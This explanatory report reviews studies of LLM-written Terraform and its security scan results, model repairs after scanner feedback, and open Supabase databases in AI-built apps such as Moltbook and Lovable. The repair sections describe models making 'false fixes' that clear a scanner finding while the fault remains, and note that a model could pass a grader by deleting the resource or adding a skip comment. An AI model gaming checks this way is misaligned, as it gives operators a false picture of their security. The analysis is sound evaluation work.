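The researchers used two prompt styles, one with only the task and one that added an example of a secure configuration. Each style had three levels of security instruction. The first level didn't mention security. The second gave general guidelines, such as encrypting data and blocking public access. The third named individual Checkov and Trivy rules and the settings they require, which is close to giving the models the exam questions in advance. Each model answered every version of every task five times:

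17 tasks × 2 styles × 3 levels × 5 runs = 510 files per model

### Files that never got a verdict

The study scored a file for security only if it passed `terraform validate`. GPT-5.4 had the highest pass rate, 85.3%, and the small model Magicoder had the lowest, 21.2%. Across all seven models, 2,132 of 3,570 files passed, so 40% got no security verdict.

Those files were not a random sample, because Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 failed mostly on complex tasks, where they referred to resources they had not declared. GPT-5.4 also wrote encryption keys and log groups that referred to each other, so Terraform could not create either one first. The researchers point out that these complex tasks matter most for security. A model that can see the error message may be able to fix such a file. Hase and colleagues gave models up to five attempts with the validation errors in the prompt, and some recent models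 then reached 80% to 90% even on harder tasks.

Of the 2,132 valid files, 413 failed at the next step, `terraform plan`. In 346 of those cases, the file declared a variable without giving it a value, like this one:

```
variable "admin_range" {
  type = string
}

resource "aws_security_group" "app" {
  name = "app"

  ingress {
    from_port   = 22
    to_port     = 22
    protocol    = "tcp"
    cidr_blocks = [var.admin_range]
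  }
}
```

Declaring the allowed address range as a variable with no default is valid Terraform, and a common way to leave the decision to the operator. But Terraform can't make a plan for a scanner to read until the variable has a value, and the source file doesn't show who may connect to port 22. The range could be the company's own addresses or `0.0.0.0/0`. A team could enter a placeholder to get a plan, but the verdict would then apply only to the placeholder. The team should scan a plan made with the values it will deploy, and scan again if those values differ between testing and production.

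The example of a secure configuration made this problem worse. It was written in a modular style, and the models that saw it declared more variables without defaults. Adding the example reduced the number of plannable files from the three large models from 562 to 422. It had almost no effect on the security verdicts.

The same problem appears in CloudFormation. Zhang and colleagues deployed model-written templates to a real AWS account for their benchmark, DPIaC-Eval, and the most common error was a parameter without a value (14.7% of all errors). Models sometimes deliberately left out a value, such as an email address for notifications, because the prompt had not supplied it.

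### Verdicts with and without security instructions

At the most detailed level of instruction, each model had 170 chances to write a file. The next table follows those files to their verdicts:

| Model | Valid, of 170 | Passed Trivy | Passed Checkov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 134 | 124 | 31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 106 | 84 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 146 | 24 | 2 |
| WizardCoder 33B | 122 | 1 | 0 |
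| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 94 | 6 | 0 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 23 | 2 | 1 |
| Magicoder 7B | 21 | 0 | 0 |

Passing validation is weak evidence that a Terraform file is secure. WizardCoder wrote nearly as many valid files as Opus 4, but only one of WizardCoder's passed either Checkov or Trivy.

Without security instructions, almost nothing passed. In the study's comparison of the three levels, only 11 files from all seven models passed Trivy at the first level, and one passed Checkov. The large models improved when the prompt mentioned security:

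| Model and scanner | No security instructions | General guidelines | Named rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, Trivy | 4 | 102 | 124 |
| Opus 4, Checkov | 0 | 4 | 31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Trivy | 5 | 78 | 84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Checkov | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4, Trivy | 2 | 51 | 24 |
| GPT-5.4, Checkov | 0 | 0 | 2 |

These figures are file counts, and the number of valid files also changed between levels. Gemini's fell from 150 at the first level to 106 at the third, so the longer instructions gave it more files that passed but fewer valid files overall.

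A few general guidelines in the prompt produced most of the improvement in Trivy results. They are easy to add to any prompt and don't depend on a particular scanner. Checkov passes became noticeably more common only for Opus 4, and only when the prompt named the rules. A pass with the rules in the prompt is weaker evidence of good judgment, because the model may just have followed the list.

### One bucket, two verdicts

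In this study, a file passed Checkov only if no check failed. It passed Trivy if it had no finding rated medium, high or critical, so Trivy could report any number of low findings without failing the file. This bucket shows the effect of that difference:

```
resource "aws_kms_key" "reports" {
  enable_key_rotation = true
}

resource "aws_s3_bucket" "reports" {
  bucket = "example-reports"
}

resource "aws_s3_bucket_server_side_encryption_configuration" "reports" {
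  bucket = aws_s3_bucket.reports.id
  rule {
    apply_server_side_encryption_by_default {
      sse_algorithm     = "aws:kms"
      kms_master_key_id = aws_kms_key.reports.arn
    }
  }
}

resource "aws_s3_bucket_public_access_block" "reports" {
  bucket                  = aws_s3_bucket.reports.id
  block_public_acls       = true
  ignore_public_acls      = true
  block_public_policy     = true
  restrict_public_buckets = true
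}

resource "aws_s3_bucket_versioning" "reports" {
  bucket = aws_s3_bucket.reports.id
  versioning_configuration {
    status = "Enabled"
  }
}
```

The bucket is private and encrypted with a key the owner controls, and it keeps old versions of its files. If any remaining Trivy findings are low severity, the file passes Trivy.

The bucket fails Checkov because it lacks at least two features, neither of which is needed to keep strangers from reading the reports. Rule CKV2_AWS_62 requires the bucket to send a notification when something happens in it, such as a new file arriving. Palo Alto Networks' *S3 buckets do not have event notifications enabled misconfiguration detected in code* rates this failure as low severity. Rule CKV_AWS_144 requires the bucket to copy its files to another region, and Palo Alto Networks' *S3 bucket cross-region replication disabled misconfiguration detected in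 code* rates this failure as low severity too. The Terraform in the study broke these two rules more often than any others, 583 and 534 times.

If the author turns off the public-access block and adds a policy that lets everyone read the bucket's contents, Checkov's overall verdict on the Terraform file is still a fail. A reader would have to look at the individual findings to notice that the bucket is now public.

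Severity ratings can also make a harmless file fail. Aqua Security's *S3 encryption should use Customer Managed Keys*, a rule from Trivy's predecessor tfsec, assigns high severity to a bucket encrypted with Amazon's keys instead of the customer's own. According to the documentation, Amazon's keys protect the data but give the owner less control. If Trivy kept that rating, a plain bucket declaration would fail even though AWS makes new buckets private, which may help explain why so few files passed at the first level.

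The study instead attributes the gap between the scanners to what they test, describing Checkov as a test of policy compliance and Trivy as a test for CVEs, which are catalogued software vulnerabilities. But Trivy's *Misconfiguration Scanning* shows that Trivy checks the settings in Terraform files, as Checkov does, and looks for CVEs separately in software packages. A fairer comparison of the rules would hold both scanners to the same standard, for example by ignoring low-severity findings in both. The study didn't do this, so its results don't show how much of the gap would remain.

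At the most detailed level, no file passed Checkov and failed Trivy. The researchers conclude that passing Checkov implies passing Trivy, but the evidence is weak because only 36 files passed Checkov at that level, 31 of them from one model. Even if 8% of such files failed Trivy, a sample of 36 would contain no failures about one time in twenty. The study's counts for the first level also appear to include an exception, since one CodeLlama file passed Checkov but none passed Trivy.

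### Why GPT-5.4 got worse under Trivy

GPT-5.4 had 51 files that passed Trivy with general guidelines but only 24 of 146 with the rules named. The researchers attribute the fall to more elaborate files. Asked for stronger security, the model added resources such as encrypted log groups in CloudWatch, Amazon's monitoring service:

```
resource "aws_cloudwatch_log_group" "traffic" {
  name       = "network-traffic"
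  kms_key_id = aws_kms_key.logs.arn
}
```

Trivy can't determine some values before deployment, including the key's identifier, the `arn`, so a rule that depends on the `arn` may raise a false positive. If this explanation is right, some of GPT-5.4's files may have failed because they were more secure than Trivy could verify.

That explanation is plausible but unproven, because the study doesn't list the findings behind these failures. It also can't be the whole explanation, since Opus 4 had the same instructions and most of its files passed.

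GPT-5.4's Trivy results varied widely by task. At least 20 of its 24 valid files passed on three simple bucket tasks, but at most four of 122 passed on the other 14 tasks. On 13 of the 17 tasks, every valid file from Opus 4 passed. Its worst result was on a private network with two subnets and routing tables, where three of eight files passed. Models tended to leave network traffic logs and restrictions on the default security group out of such networks. A missing log makes an attack harder to investigate but doesn't let anyone in, so even the harder Trivy failures need reading one by one.

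### What happened after scanner feedback

The researchers then gave each model the raw output of both scanners for its faulty files and asked for one revision. They report large improvements as percentages of the valid files. Those percentages hide a loss, because many revised files were missing from the second round:

| Model | Valid files before | Passed Trivy | Passed Checkov | Valid files after | Passed Trivy | Passed Checkov |
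|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 410 | 233 | 35 | 346 | 172 | 72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 401 | 172 | 2 | 341 | 133 | 34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 435 | 77 | 2 | 355 | 218 | 10 |
| WizardCoder 33B | 397 | 2 | 0 | 171 | 72 | 0 |

(The Trivy counts and the earlier Checkov counts follow from the study's percentages.)

WizardCoder's pass rate under Trivy rose from 0.5% to 42.1%, but 226 of its 397 valid files had dropped out, most likely because the revised versions no longer passed validation. As a share of all 397 original files, the pass rate rose to 18%, which is still a real gain. GPT-5.4 also made a real gain.

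Gemini and Opus 4 had fewer Trivy passes after the revision than before. The researchers say this is because 60 Gemini files and 64 Opus 4 files had already passed both scanners and were not revised. But at most two Gemini files and 35 Opus 4 files could have passed both, because only that many had passed Checkov. Adding those files back would still leave both models with fewer Trivy passes than before.

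One possible reason is that clearing a Checkov finding often requires adding to the configuration. For example, to satisfy the replication rule, a model has to declare a second bucket, which needs its own encryption and public-access block. If the model omits them, the revised file has a high-severity finding in place of a low-severity one.

### The 8.4% figure and the Mitsubishi study

In DPIaC-Eval, Zhang and colleagues had six models write CloudFormation templates for 153 tasks, revise them after errors and deploy them. Only 8.4% of the templates that Checkov could assess passed every applicable check, an even lower rate than the Terraform study found for Opus 4.

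That sounds alarming, but the same templates passed 75.3% of their individual checks, not far from the median of 71% that Verdet and colleagues found in human-written AWS projects. A template needs only one failure to miss the standard, and the chance of at least one rises quickly with the number of checks. If nine checks each passed 75.3% of the time, independently of one another, the share of templates passing all nine would be:

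0.753⁹ = 0.08

Real checks are not independent, but the calculation shows that a rate of 8% can occur without any serious faults. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rate to "critical failures" in one or two policies, although a missing backup would keep a template from having a clean record just as an open database would.

They also report a compliance rate of 20.2%, which includes templates that no Checkov rule applied to. These count as clean because nothing failed. If x is their share of all templates, the two rates give:

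0.202 = x + (1 − x) × 0.084

x = 0.13

By this estimate, about one template in eight got a clean result without Checkov testing anything in it.

Hase and colleagues at Mitsubishi Electric and its research laboratories counted failed checks rather than clean files. The model-written files typically failed five to fifteen checks each. GPT-5 mini had the most failures, with 3,925 over 458 tasks, or 8.6 per task. Only 343 of those, or 0.75 per task, were rated high. A team that blocked every file with a failed check would stop nearly everything this model wrote. Blocking only files with high-rated failures would let some through and leave far fewer findings to examine.

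All three studies used older models. DPIaC-Eval tested GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 and two DeepSeek models. The Mitsubishi study used smaller models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4. The pass rates probably understate what current models can do, especially at writing valid files. The effect of the pass criteria doesn't depend on the model, since any file without replication fails a test that requires it.

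### Choosing which rules block deployment

If one failed check fails the whole file, nearly every file fails, so a team learns very little about harm from a failure. It learns more from a pass, but only about the faults that the rules cover. The Terraform study, for instance, had no tasks centred on databases or access policies, so a team can learn little from its pass rates about open databases or excessive permissions.

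The default behavior of Checkov is the strict version. It returns an error, which normally stops a deployment, unless every check passes or the author has skipped it. A team can instead list the rules that should block:

```
checkov -f main.tf --hard-fail-on CKV_AWS_20,CKV_AWS_24,CKV_AWS_54
```

These rules cover a public ACL, an SSH port open to everyone and a public-access block that permits public policies. With this command, Checkov still reports that the example bucket lacks notifications and replication, but the deployment continues. If the author sets `block_public_policy` to false, CKV_AWS_54 fails and the deployment stops.

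A rule belongs on the blocking list if the fault it detects could by itself expose data or give an attacker control, and if the scanner can usually detect that fault from the file. If the setting is sometimes intentional, as with a public website, the team also needs a way to approve exceptions. Rules about backups, notifications and monitoring can stay in the report unless losing the data or the service would be a disaster for that system, so a bank might well block a database without backups.

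Published severity ratings are a reasonable starting point for deciding which rules should block a bucket. AWS lists replication and notifications alongside blocking public access as recommended bucket settings, but it rates public read access as critical. Checkov also accepts a severity level in place of rule numbers. Naming the rules takes more work, but it avoids blocking a bucket because someone rated the choice of encryption key as high severity.

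Teams also have to decide how to handle rules they haven't considered yet. With `--hard-fail-on`, only the listed rules block deployments, so a new rule for a serious fault won't block anything until someone adds it to the list. With `--soft-fail-on`, every rule blocks except those listed, so a new rule takes effect at the next upgrade and may stop deployments over something minor. For most teams, `--hard-fail-on` is easier, provided that someone reads the list of new rules at each upgrade.

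A scan can come back clean because the scanner had nothing to test. Before accepting a clean result, the pipeline should confirm that the file passed validation, that Terraform could make a plan with the real values, and that at least one blocking rule applied to a resource in the file. If no blocking rule covers any resource in the file, a person should review it.

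## Model-written repairs that clear the finding

A clean scan after a repair is weaker evidence than a clean scan of a new file, because the model edited the file to get that result. The model may have removed the fault, or it may have changed only the detail the rule looks for. A repair that makes the finding disappear while the fault remains is a false fix.

The Terraform study in the previous section counted how many files passed after scanner feedback but did not check whether the faults were gone. Two other studies from 2026 examine repairs more closely. One measures success by the scanner result alone, and the other also uses human reviewers.

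### Seventy faulty files

Chauhan (2026), in *IaC-Guard-V*, tested repairs on 50 Terraform and 20 Kubernetes files, each chosen for a different Checkov rule that it fails. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open model Llama 4 Maverick repaired every file in three ways:

- With a general request, the model received the file and an instruction to fix the security misconfiguration, but not the name of the rule.
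- With the rule named, it also received the rule's number and description and the location of the fault, and had to answer in JSON.
- With feedback, it started from the same prompt as in the second method. If the repair failed, it received the failed version and Checkov's output, and had up to two more attempts.

70 files × 3 models × 3 methods = 630 runs

A repair succeeded if Checkov could parse the file, the target rule no longer failed, and no rule failed that had not failed in the original. The Terraform success rates were:

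| Model | General request | Rule named | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 46% | 34% | 92% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 32% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 42% | 70% |

On the Kubernetes files, both Claude models succeeded every time with every method. Maverick succeeded 45% of the time with the general request, 95% with the rule named and 100% with feedback.

The general request understates how well the models did, because many of the Terraform files have several faults and a model that repaired a real fault other than the target got no credit. Surprisingly, naming the rule lowered the Terraform rates further. Chauhan suggests that packing a whole file into JSON can garble it or cut it short, and that a model told about one resource tends to overlook others with the same fault.

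The second explanation is partly about the test, which checks for violations of the target rule anywhere in the file and so counts a correctly repaired resource as a failure if another resource breaks the same rule. Chauhan attributes the failures on two files to this and reports that excluding them raises the Opus rate from 92% to 98%. But 92% of 50 files is 46, and 46 of the remaining 48 is 96%, not 98%.

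Most of the gain from feedback came quickly. Opus repaired 17 Terraform files on the first attempt, 28 on the second and one on the third. The gain was largest for faults that exposed something to the public, where the three models together succeeded in 3 of 18 cases with the general request and 17 of 18 with feedback.

Chauhan concludes that checking repairs matters more than choosing a stronger model, because Maverick with feedback beat Opus without it at about a twelfth of the cost per success. That comparison favours feedback, because the models that received it saw the same verdicts that were then used to grade them.

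### An edit to the wrong attribute

One of the files describes how to start virtual machines. Without the lines for the disk image and the machine type, it reads:

```
resource "aws_launch_configuration" "lc" {
  associate_public_ip_address = true
}
```

It fails CKV_AWS_8, which requires encrypted disks. Sonnet 4.6 changed `associate_public_ip_address` to `false` and left the disk unencrypted. The file needed this block instead:

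```
  root_block_device {
    encrypted = true
  }
```

A reviewer in a hurry might approve Sonnet's edit, because taking a machine off the internet looks like a security improvement. Checkov still reported the missing encryption, so the repair failed. With that feedback, Sonnet fixed it correctly on its second attempt.

Sonnet's first edit could also cut off a server that needs a public address, and none of the three conditions tests for that. A repair that encrypted the disk but also removed the address would have counted as a success.

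### The scanner as judge

In this study, the faulty files come from Checkov's own test suite, and Checkov also provides the feedback and grades the repairs. Any gap in a rule therefore affects the grade as well as the finding. A model could meet all three conditions by deleting the faulty resource from a file that contains others. As the conditions are written, it could also meet them by adding a comment that tells Checkov to skip the check.

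The study does not report that any model did either of these things. But Chauhan inspected by hand the 35 Terraform runs that failed with feedback, not the successful ones, and leaves to future work a human review of whether repairs preserve intent. The study records the size of each edit but does not reject a repair because the edit is large. Feedback doesn't protect against false fixes either, since the process stops at the first version that passes, even if the fault remains.

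For many rules, it is hard to clear the finding without fixing the problem. Setting `encrypted` to true, for example, clears the finding and encrypts the disk. Missing encryption was the most common kind of fault in the Terraform files, and the models repaired 97% of those cases when given feedback. A pass after a repair is good evidence of a fix when the rule tests the protective setting itself, but much weaker evidence when the rule tests one sign of a broader problem, as rules about wildcards do.

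### Repairs that break something else

Even a sound repair can undo a protection elsewhere in the file. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) followed Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large through up to five rounds of feedback on the IaC-Eval tasks. Across 5,968 runs, they looked for checks that passed in one round and failed in the next.

Checks lost during repair can be counted in two ways, because one check can apply to several resources. If two buckets pass an encryption check and a repair leaves one of them unencrypted, the broad count includes this as a lost check because one bucket now fails. The strict count excludes it because the other bucket still passes. The share of runs that lost a check at some point was 13.8% by the broad count and 3.3% by the strict count.

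Agyekum and Santos prefer the strict figure, but it leaves out real harm such as the unencrypted bucket. The broad figure can count harm that didn't happen. If one bucket passes a check and another fails it, both before and after a repair, the broad figure includes a lost check although nothing has changed.

In 28.5% of runs, at least one check went back and forth between passing and failing, which is hard to reconcile with either of the earlier figures. Each of those checks must have gone from a pass to a fail at some point, so at least 28.5% of runs should have lost a check. One possible reason is that the earlier counts compare only consecutive rounds that both have Checkov results, and a round with invalid syntax has none.

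The three checks that most often alternated between passing and failing all concern IAM policies. One of them, CKV_AWS_356, flags a wildcard in a statement's resource. The models may have been switching between policies that satisfied different rules, as one would expect if they edited to clear the latest finding without working out which permissions the role needed.

The average share of checks passed rose from 73.2% in the original files to 83.1% after three rounds, then barely moved (83.4% and 82.6%). Runs that finished early dropped out, so these averages cover different sets of files. Still, Chauhan also found little gain after the second attempt, so a limit of two or three rounds seems sensible. A team should keep every version and compare complete scans, since the last version is not always the best. Agyekum and Santos suggest telling the model which checks already pass, but have not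 tested this.

### Five checks and then a person

*TerraProbe* starts from the suspicion that a cleared finding proves little about the repair. Its researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet one attempt each at 96 Terraform repairs. They had planted a single fault in 28 of the cases, and the other 68 were modules from public repositories. They gave the models the file and the finding and asked for a minimal patch.

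The results for Gemini, the study's main model, were:

| Check after the repair | Passed, of 96 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The target finding is gone | 80 | 83.3% |
| Checkov reports no findings at all | 10 | 10.4% |
| `terraform validate` succeeds | 87 | 90.6% |
| `terraform plan` succeeds | 38 | 39.6% |
| The plan can be compared with the original's | 37 | 38.5% |

The 83.3% and 10.4% rates measure different things, so the gap between them is less damning than it looks. The model was prompted to address only the one finding and leave unrelated resources alone. A model that did so would leave every other finding in place, so the 10.4% mostly reflects how many findings the files had to begin with. Chauhan's condition, that a repair must not add a failing rule, is a fairer test of a single edit.

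The model's repairs are not the main reason for the low rate for plans either. Many of the public modules could not produce a plan even before the repair, because the test environment could not load their dependencies. Only 14 of the 68 repairs to public modules reached the last step, compared with 23 of the 28 repairs to planted faults.

Human reviewers then examined all 37 comparable repairs. They judged whether the fault behind the finding was gone, which neither Checkov nor the plan could establish. In a separate probe, the researchers added scaffolding to get more of the public modules to produce a plan, and the reviewers judged 31 repairs from that probe too:

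| Source of the file | Sound | False fix | Finding still there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults (23) | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Public modules (14) | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Public modules, with scaffolding (31) | 28 | 0 | 3 |

*TerraProbe*'s headline result comes from the second row, where 10 of 14 repairs (71.4%) were false fixes. Nine involved wildcards in access policies. *TerraProbe* reports that these repaired policies no longer triggered the rule but still granted access to every resource. The tenth left a placeholder credential where a program could still reach it.

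### How far the 71.4% holds

With only 14 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the false-fix rate runs from 45% to 88%. Even that range is probably too narrow, because it treats the cases as independent, while nine of the ten false fixes involve the same rule and follow much the same pattern.

The scaffolding changes the picture more. It raised the number of public modules with comparable plans from 14 to 45, and the 31 repairs in the third row appear to be the additional ones. Together the two groups give:

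false fixes = 10 / (14 + 31) = 22%

without the one dominant rule = 1 / (45 − 9) = 3%

The paper's abstract gives the 71.4% but leaves out the result with scaffolding. The modules that could produce a plan without scaffolding were not a random sample, and they seem to have included unusually many cases under that one rule. An earlier experiment by Low, Cheh and Chen, cited in *TerraProbe*, suggests a lower rate. GPT-4 cleared 84.7% of Checkov's alarms, but 20.4% of the apparent successes either broke the file's format or did not address the fault.

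*TerraProbe* argues that false fixes are not limited to one model, since reviewers found nine among GPT-4o's 14 repairs to public modules and eight among Claude's. The differences between the models are not statistically significant, but samples of 14 are too small to reliably detect even large differences. All three models also worked on the same corpus, so an unusual group of files would affect them all.

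The paper's figures for GPT-4o and Claude are also inconsistent. It reports comparable plans for 42.7% of GPT-4o's 96 repairs and 47.0% of Claude's, or 41 and 45 repairs, but its table of human judgements has 37 for each model, and it doesn't explain the difference. It also reports that 80.0% of GPT-4o's nine false fixes and 85.7% of Claude's eight introduced a new finding. Neither percentage is possible with those totals. The nearest possible values are 77.8% (seven of nine) and 87.5% (seven of eight). Until someone corrects these figures, the evidence from these two models deserves little weight.

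### What CKV2_AWS_11 checks

The paper describes the dominant rule, CKV2_AWS_11, as a check for wildcard resources in IAM policies, but Checkov's policy index titles it "Ensure VPC flow logging is enabled in all VPCs". A VPC is a private network on AWS, and its flow logs record the traffic. Palo Alto Networks' *AWS VPC Flow Logs not enabled misconfiguration detected in code* describes the rule with the matching number the same way and rates a failure as low severity. Checkov's index lists wildcard resources under CKV_AWS_355 and CKV_AWS_356.

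One possibility is that the researchers used the wrong rule number but described the nine repairs correctly. In that case, the finding of false fixes still holds, but readers can't tell which rule has the gap. The paper's explanation of how the rule goes wrong and its advice to send every repair under CKV2_AWS_11 to a person would both refer to the wrong rule.

The headline result is weaker if the number is right. In that case, the scanner flagged missing traffic logs, and the reviewers marked the repairs as false because of wildcards that the finding didn't mention. The prompt had told the models not to touch unrelated resources, so a repair that added the log and left an old wildcard alone would have been correct. If all nine cases were like that, only one false fix in 14 would remain.

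A flow log may also need a role with permission to write it, and Palo Alto Networks includes one in its sample repair. A model could easily give such a role a wildcard resource, which would trigger new IAM findings. Nine of the ten false fixes did introduce a new finding, but *TerraProbe* reports wildcards in the original files too, so this explanation is only a guess. The archived prompts should settle the question, because each contains the rule's name as well as its number.

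The study documents a plausible way for repairs to fail but gives no usable estimate of how often they do, so false fixes could still be common.

### New findings as a warning sign

*TerraProbe* reports that every false fix passed all five automated checks, but the nine that introduced a new finding cannot have passed the second, which requires a file with no findings. Chauhan's third condition, which fails any repair that adds a failing rule, might have rejected most of them.

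A team could use new findings as a cheap filter. Applied to all the repairs that the reviewers judged for Gemini, it would flag:

false fixes: 9 / 10 = 90%

sound repairs: (10 + 0 + 6) / (23 + 3 + 28) = 16 / 54 = 30%

Flagging three in ten sound repairs is tolerable if flagged repairs only go to a person, but not if the pipeline rejects them outright. The 90% figure also depends on the nine disputed cases, so it may not hold for other rules.

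### Comparing permissions before and after

For findings about excessive access, a better test ignores the wording of the policy and compares what it allows. *TerraProbe* recommends comparing permissions before and after the repair, for example with AWS's IAM Access Analyzer. The solver comparison described earlier has four possible results, and each has a clear meaning when the repair was supposed to reduce access:

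| Comparison of the two policies | Meaning for the repair |
|---|---|
| They allow the same requests | It removed nothing, so it is a false fix |
| The new policy allows strictly less | It removed some access, though perhaps not the right access |
| The new policy allows strictly more | It made the problem worse |
| Each allows something the other forbids | It exchanged some permissions for others |

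AWS's CheckNoNewAccess fails a repaired policy only if it may allow more than the original, so a false fix that leaves access unchanged would pass. To catch it, the team has to swap the two policies and expect a FAIL, which indicates that the original allowed something the repaired version does not.

A repair can strictly reduce permissions and still not reduce them enough. *TerraProbe* says that no false fix improved the permissions, but it describes one in which the allowed actions did shrink. The reviewers still counted it as a false fix because too much access remained, though a before-and-after comparison alone would have shown an improvement.

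The team can avoid this by specifying which access the repair must remove. Suppose the `report-builder` role can read every file in the account, and the repair is meant to stop it from reading salary files. CheckAccessNotGranted can test whether the repaired policy still allows `s3:GetObject` on files under `salaries/`. If it does, the repair has failed, even if Checkov no longer reports the finding. The test should cover all the policies attached to the role, because another policy may grant the same permission.

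*TerraProbe* also provides a simpler filter, which reads the Terraform plan and counts policy statements whose resource is a lone asterisk. By the paper's account, it flags all nine wildcard cases but misses the credential. It would also flag a policy that uses a wildcard to deny access, because it doesn't check whether a statement allows or denies. The filter needs a plan, and Terraform could not produce one for most of the public modules in the test environment. Plans should fail far less often in a company's own pipeline, which would have the right credentials and modules.

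### Human review of powerful roles

*TerraProbe* recommends that a person review every repair to a highly privileged resource, even if it passes all the automated checks. Reviewing all repairs by hand would be slow, and there is little to review when a repair only adds a missing `encrypted` line. Review matters more for a role that can change other roles, read secrets or delete data, because a false fix leaves those permissions open to an attacker.

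The reviewer needs more than the edited lines and a passing scan. A policy's text can change a lot while the policy still allows the same requests, which is why the paper rates the wildcard cases as hard to detect. It helps to show the reviewer a few requests that the role could make before the repair and can still make afterwards. Someone who knows the application can then decide whether `report-builder` should be able to read `salaries/may.csv`.

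The same information could go to the model. The prompt in *TerraProbe* gave the rule's name and location but not the security property that the repair should restore. The researchers expect that stating the property would reduce false fixes, and they plan to test this next. A message that the role can still read the salary files would also be more useful feedback than a rule number, because the model could not clear it just by rewording the policy.

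## Databases left open by AI-built apps

The most important security setting in an app built by a language model may not be in any Terraform file or Kubernetes manifest. Many of these apps keep their data in a hosted database that visitors' browsers query directly, and rules written in SQL control what each visitor can read. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found private data open to strangers in many of these apps because the rules were missing or wrong.

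### How row-level security works

In a traditional web app, the browser talks to a server program, which checks who the user is before it queries the database. Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases, lets developers leave out that program. The browser then sends queries straight to the database with a public key, which anyone can find in the site's code. The key is safe to publish if the database itself limits what someone with the key can see.

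PostgreSQL does this with row-level security. The owner switches it on for each table and then writes rules, called policies. Each policy contains an expression that PostgreSQL tests on every row:

```
alter table messages enable row level security;

create policy "participants read" on messages
  for select
  using (auth.uid() = sender_id or auth.uid() = recipient_id);
```

`select` is the SQL command for reading, and `auth.uid()` is the ID of the logged-in user. If Alice asks for every message, she gets only those she sent or received, and a visitor who has not logged in gets none.

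A table with row-level security on but no policy returns no rows to the browser. If row-level security is off, any policies on the table have no effect. Supabase's *Row Level Security* explains that every role with a grant on the table can then read and change it. In many projects, that includes the role for visitors who haven't logged in.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, went viral in late January 2026. Its founder said AI had written all of the code, a practice known as vibe coding. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports that its researchers, browsing the site as ordinary visitors, found the Supabase key in the site's JavaScript within minutes. They used the key to query the database, which returned the agents' access tokens. With row-level security on, the query should have returned an empty list or an error.

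The researchers could read 1.5 million of these tokens, each of which let its holder post as the corresponding agent. They could also read 4,060 private conversations, some containing keys to OpenAI accounts, and about 35,000 email addresses. Of those addresses, 29,631 came from a sign-up list for a planned product. Reuters' *'Moltbook' social media site for AI agents had big security hole* (2026) reports that more than 6,000 belonged to the agents' owners, which roughly accounts for the rest.

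Strangers could also change data, which Wiz proved by editing a live post. An attacker could have planted instructions in posts for other people's agents to read, though Wiz does not report that anyone did.

Wiz reported the fault at 22:06 UTC on 31 January. Moltbook's team closed it in four rounds:

| Time (UTC) | What the team closed |
|---|---|
| 23:29 | the tables of agents, owners and site administrators |
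| 00:13 | private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
| 00:44 | changes to posts by strangers |
| 01:00 | three more tables, including the sign-up list |

Three hours is fast, but something was still open after each of the first three rounds. Wiz traces the exposure to a single configuration setting, but each table has its own copy of that setting. A complete list of tables without row-level security would have saved the team some searching.

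In *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026), Gal Nagli of Wiz says the company had found the same exposure in many other vibe-coded apps. Nagli didn't say how many, but an earlier scan of apps from another service produced a count.

### Apps built with Lovable

Lovable is a service that builds web apps from descriptions in ordinary language. On 20 March 2025 Matt Palmer, who works for its competitor Replit, altered a query on a Lovable-built site called Linkable and received the email addresses of about 500 users. He and a colleague then looked for the same fault in other Lovable projects (Palmer, 2025, *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*). Their script opened the homepages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's showcase, recorded each page's requests to outside services, and resent those requests, changed to ask for all the data. It found 303 open endpoints in 170 projects (10.3%).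 The exposed data included phone numbers, payment details and API keys.

The true share could be higher, because the script never logged in or went beyond the homepages. It could also be lower, because Palmer does not explain how the scan excluded tables that were meant to be public. Three of the six example addresses lead to functions that appear to return access keys or tokens, and row-level security on a table doesn't control who may call a function. Those apps may have had a second fault that checking their tables would miss.

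Palmer emailed Lovable on 21 March and published the vulnerability on 29 May. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), Lovable disputes the entry, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own app's data. This argument is reasonable for decisions about who should see which data, since only the customer knows that. It is much weaker for a table with no protection at all, because Lovable could detect that without asking, and a customer who chose Lovable to avoid writing code is unlikely to notice.

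In April, between those two dates, Lovable added a security scan. By Palmer's account, it checked only whether a table had some policy, not whether the policy was right. For example, when Palmer retested the Linkable site on 24 May, row-level security appeared to work for logged-in users, but when he removed the login from the request, he could read everything in the database. He could also add a record that marked him as having paid, without paying. *CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes the general fault as policies that "don't match the business logic".

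### What the database host can check

Scanning Terraform files or Kubernetes manifests with Checkov, Trivy or KICS would not have caught these faults, because the tables in a hosted database are usually created with SQL, even if a team creates the database itself with Terraform. A search for exposed keys would have found Moltbook's Supabase key, but that key was working as intended.

A deterministic check was nevertheless possible. Supabase's *Advisors* documents a set of fixed rules that inspect the live database, so they don't depend on how anyone created the tables. Neon's *Data API Advisors* describes similar rules from another PostgreSQL host. The documentation gives these levels:

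| State of the table | Supabase | Neon |
|---|---|---|
| Row-level security off | error | error |
| On, but no policy | info | info |
| On, everyone may change any row | warning | warning |
| On, everyone may read any row | warning | no finding |

The first row covers the fault that Wiz found. Another Supabase rule covers unprotected tables with column names on a list of sensitive names. The list includes `api_key`, a column in Moltbook's table of agents, but not `email`, so that rule alone could have missed the sign-up list.

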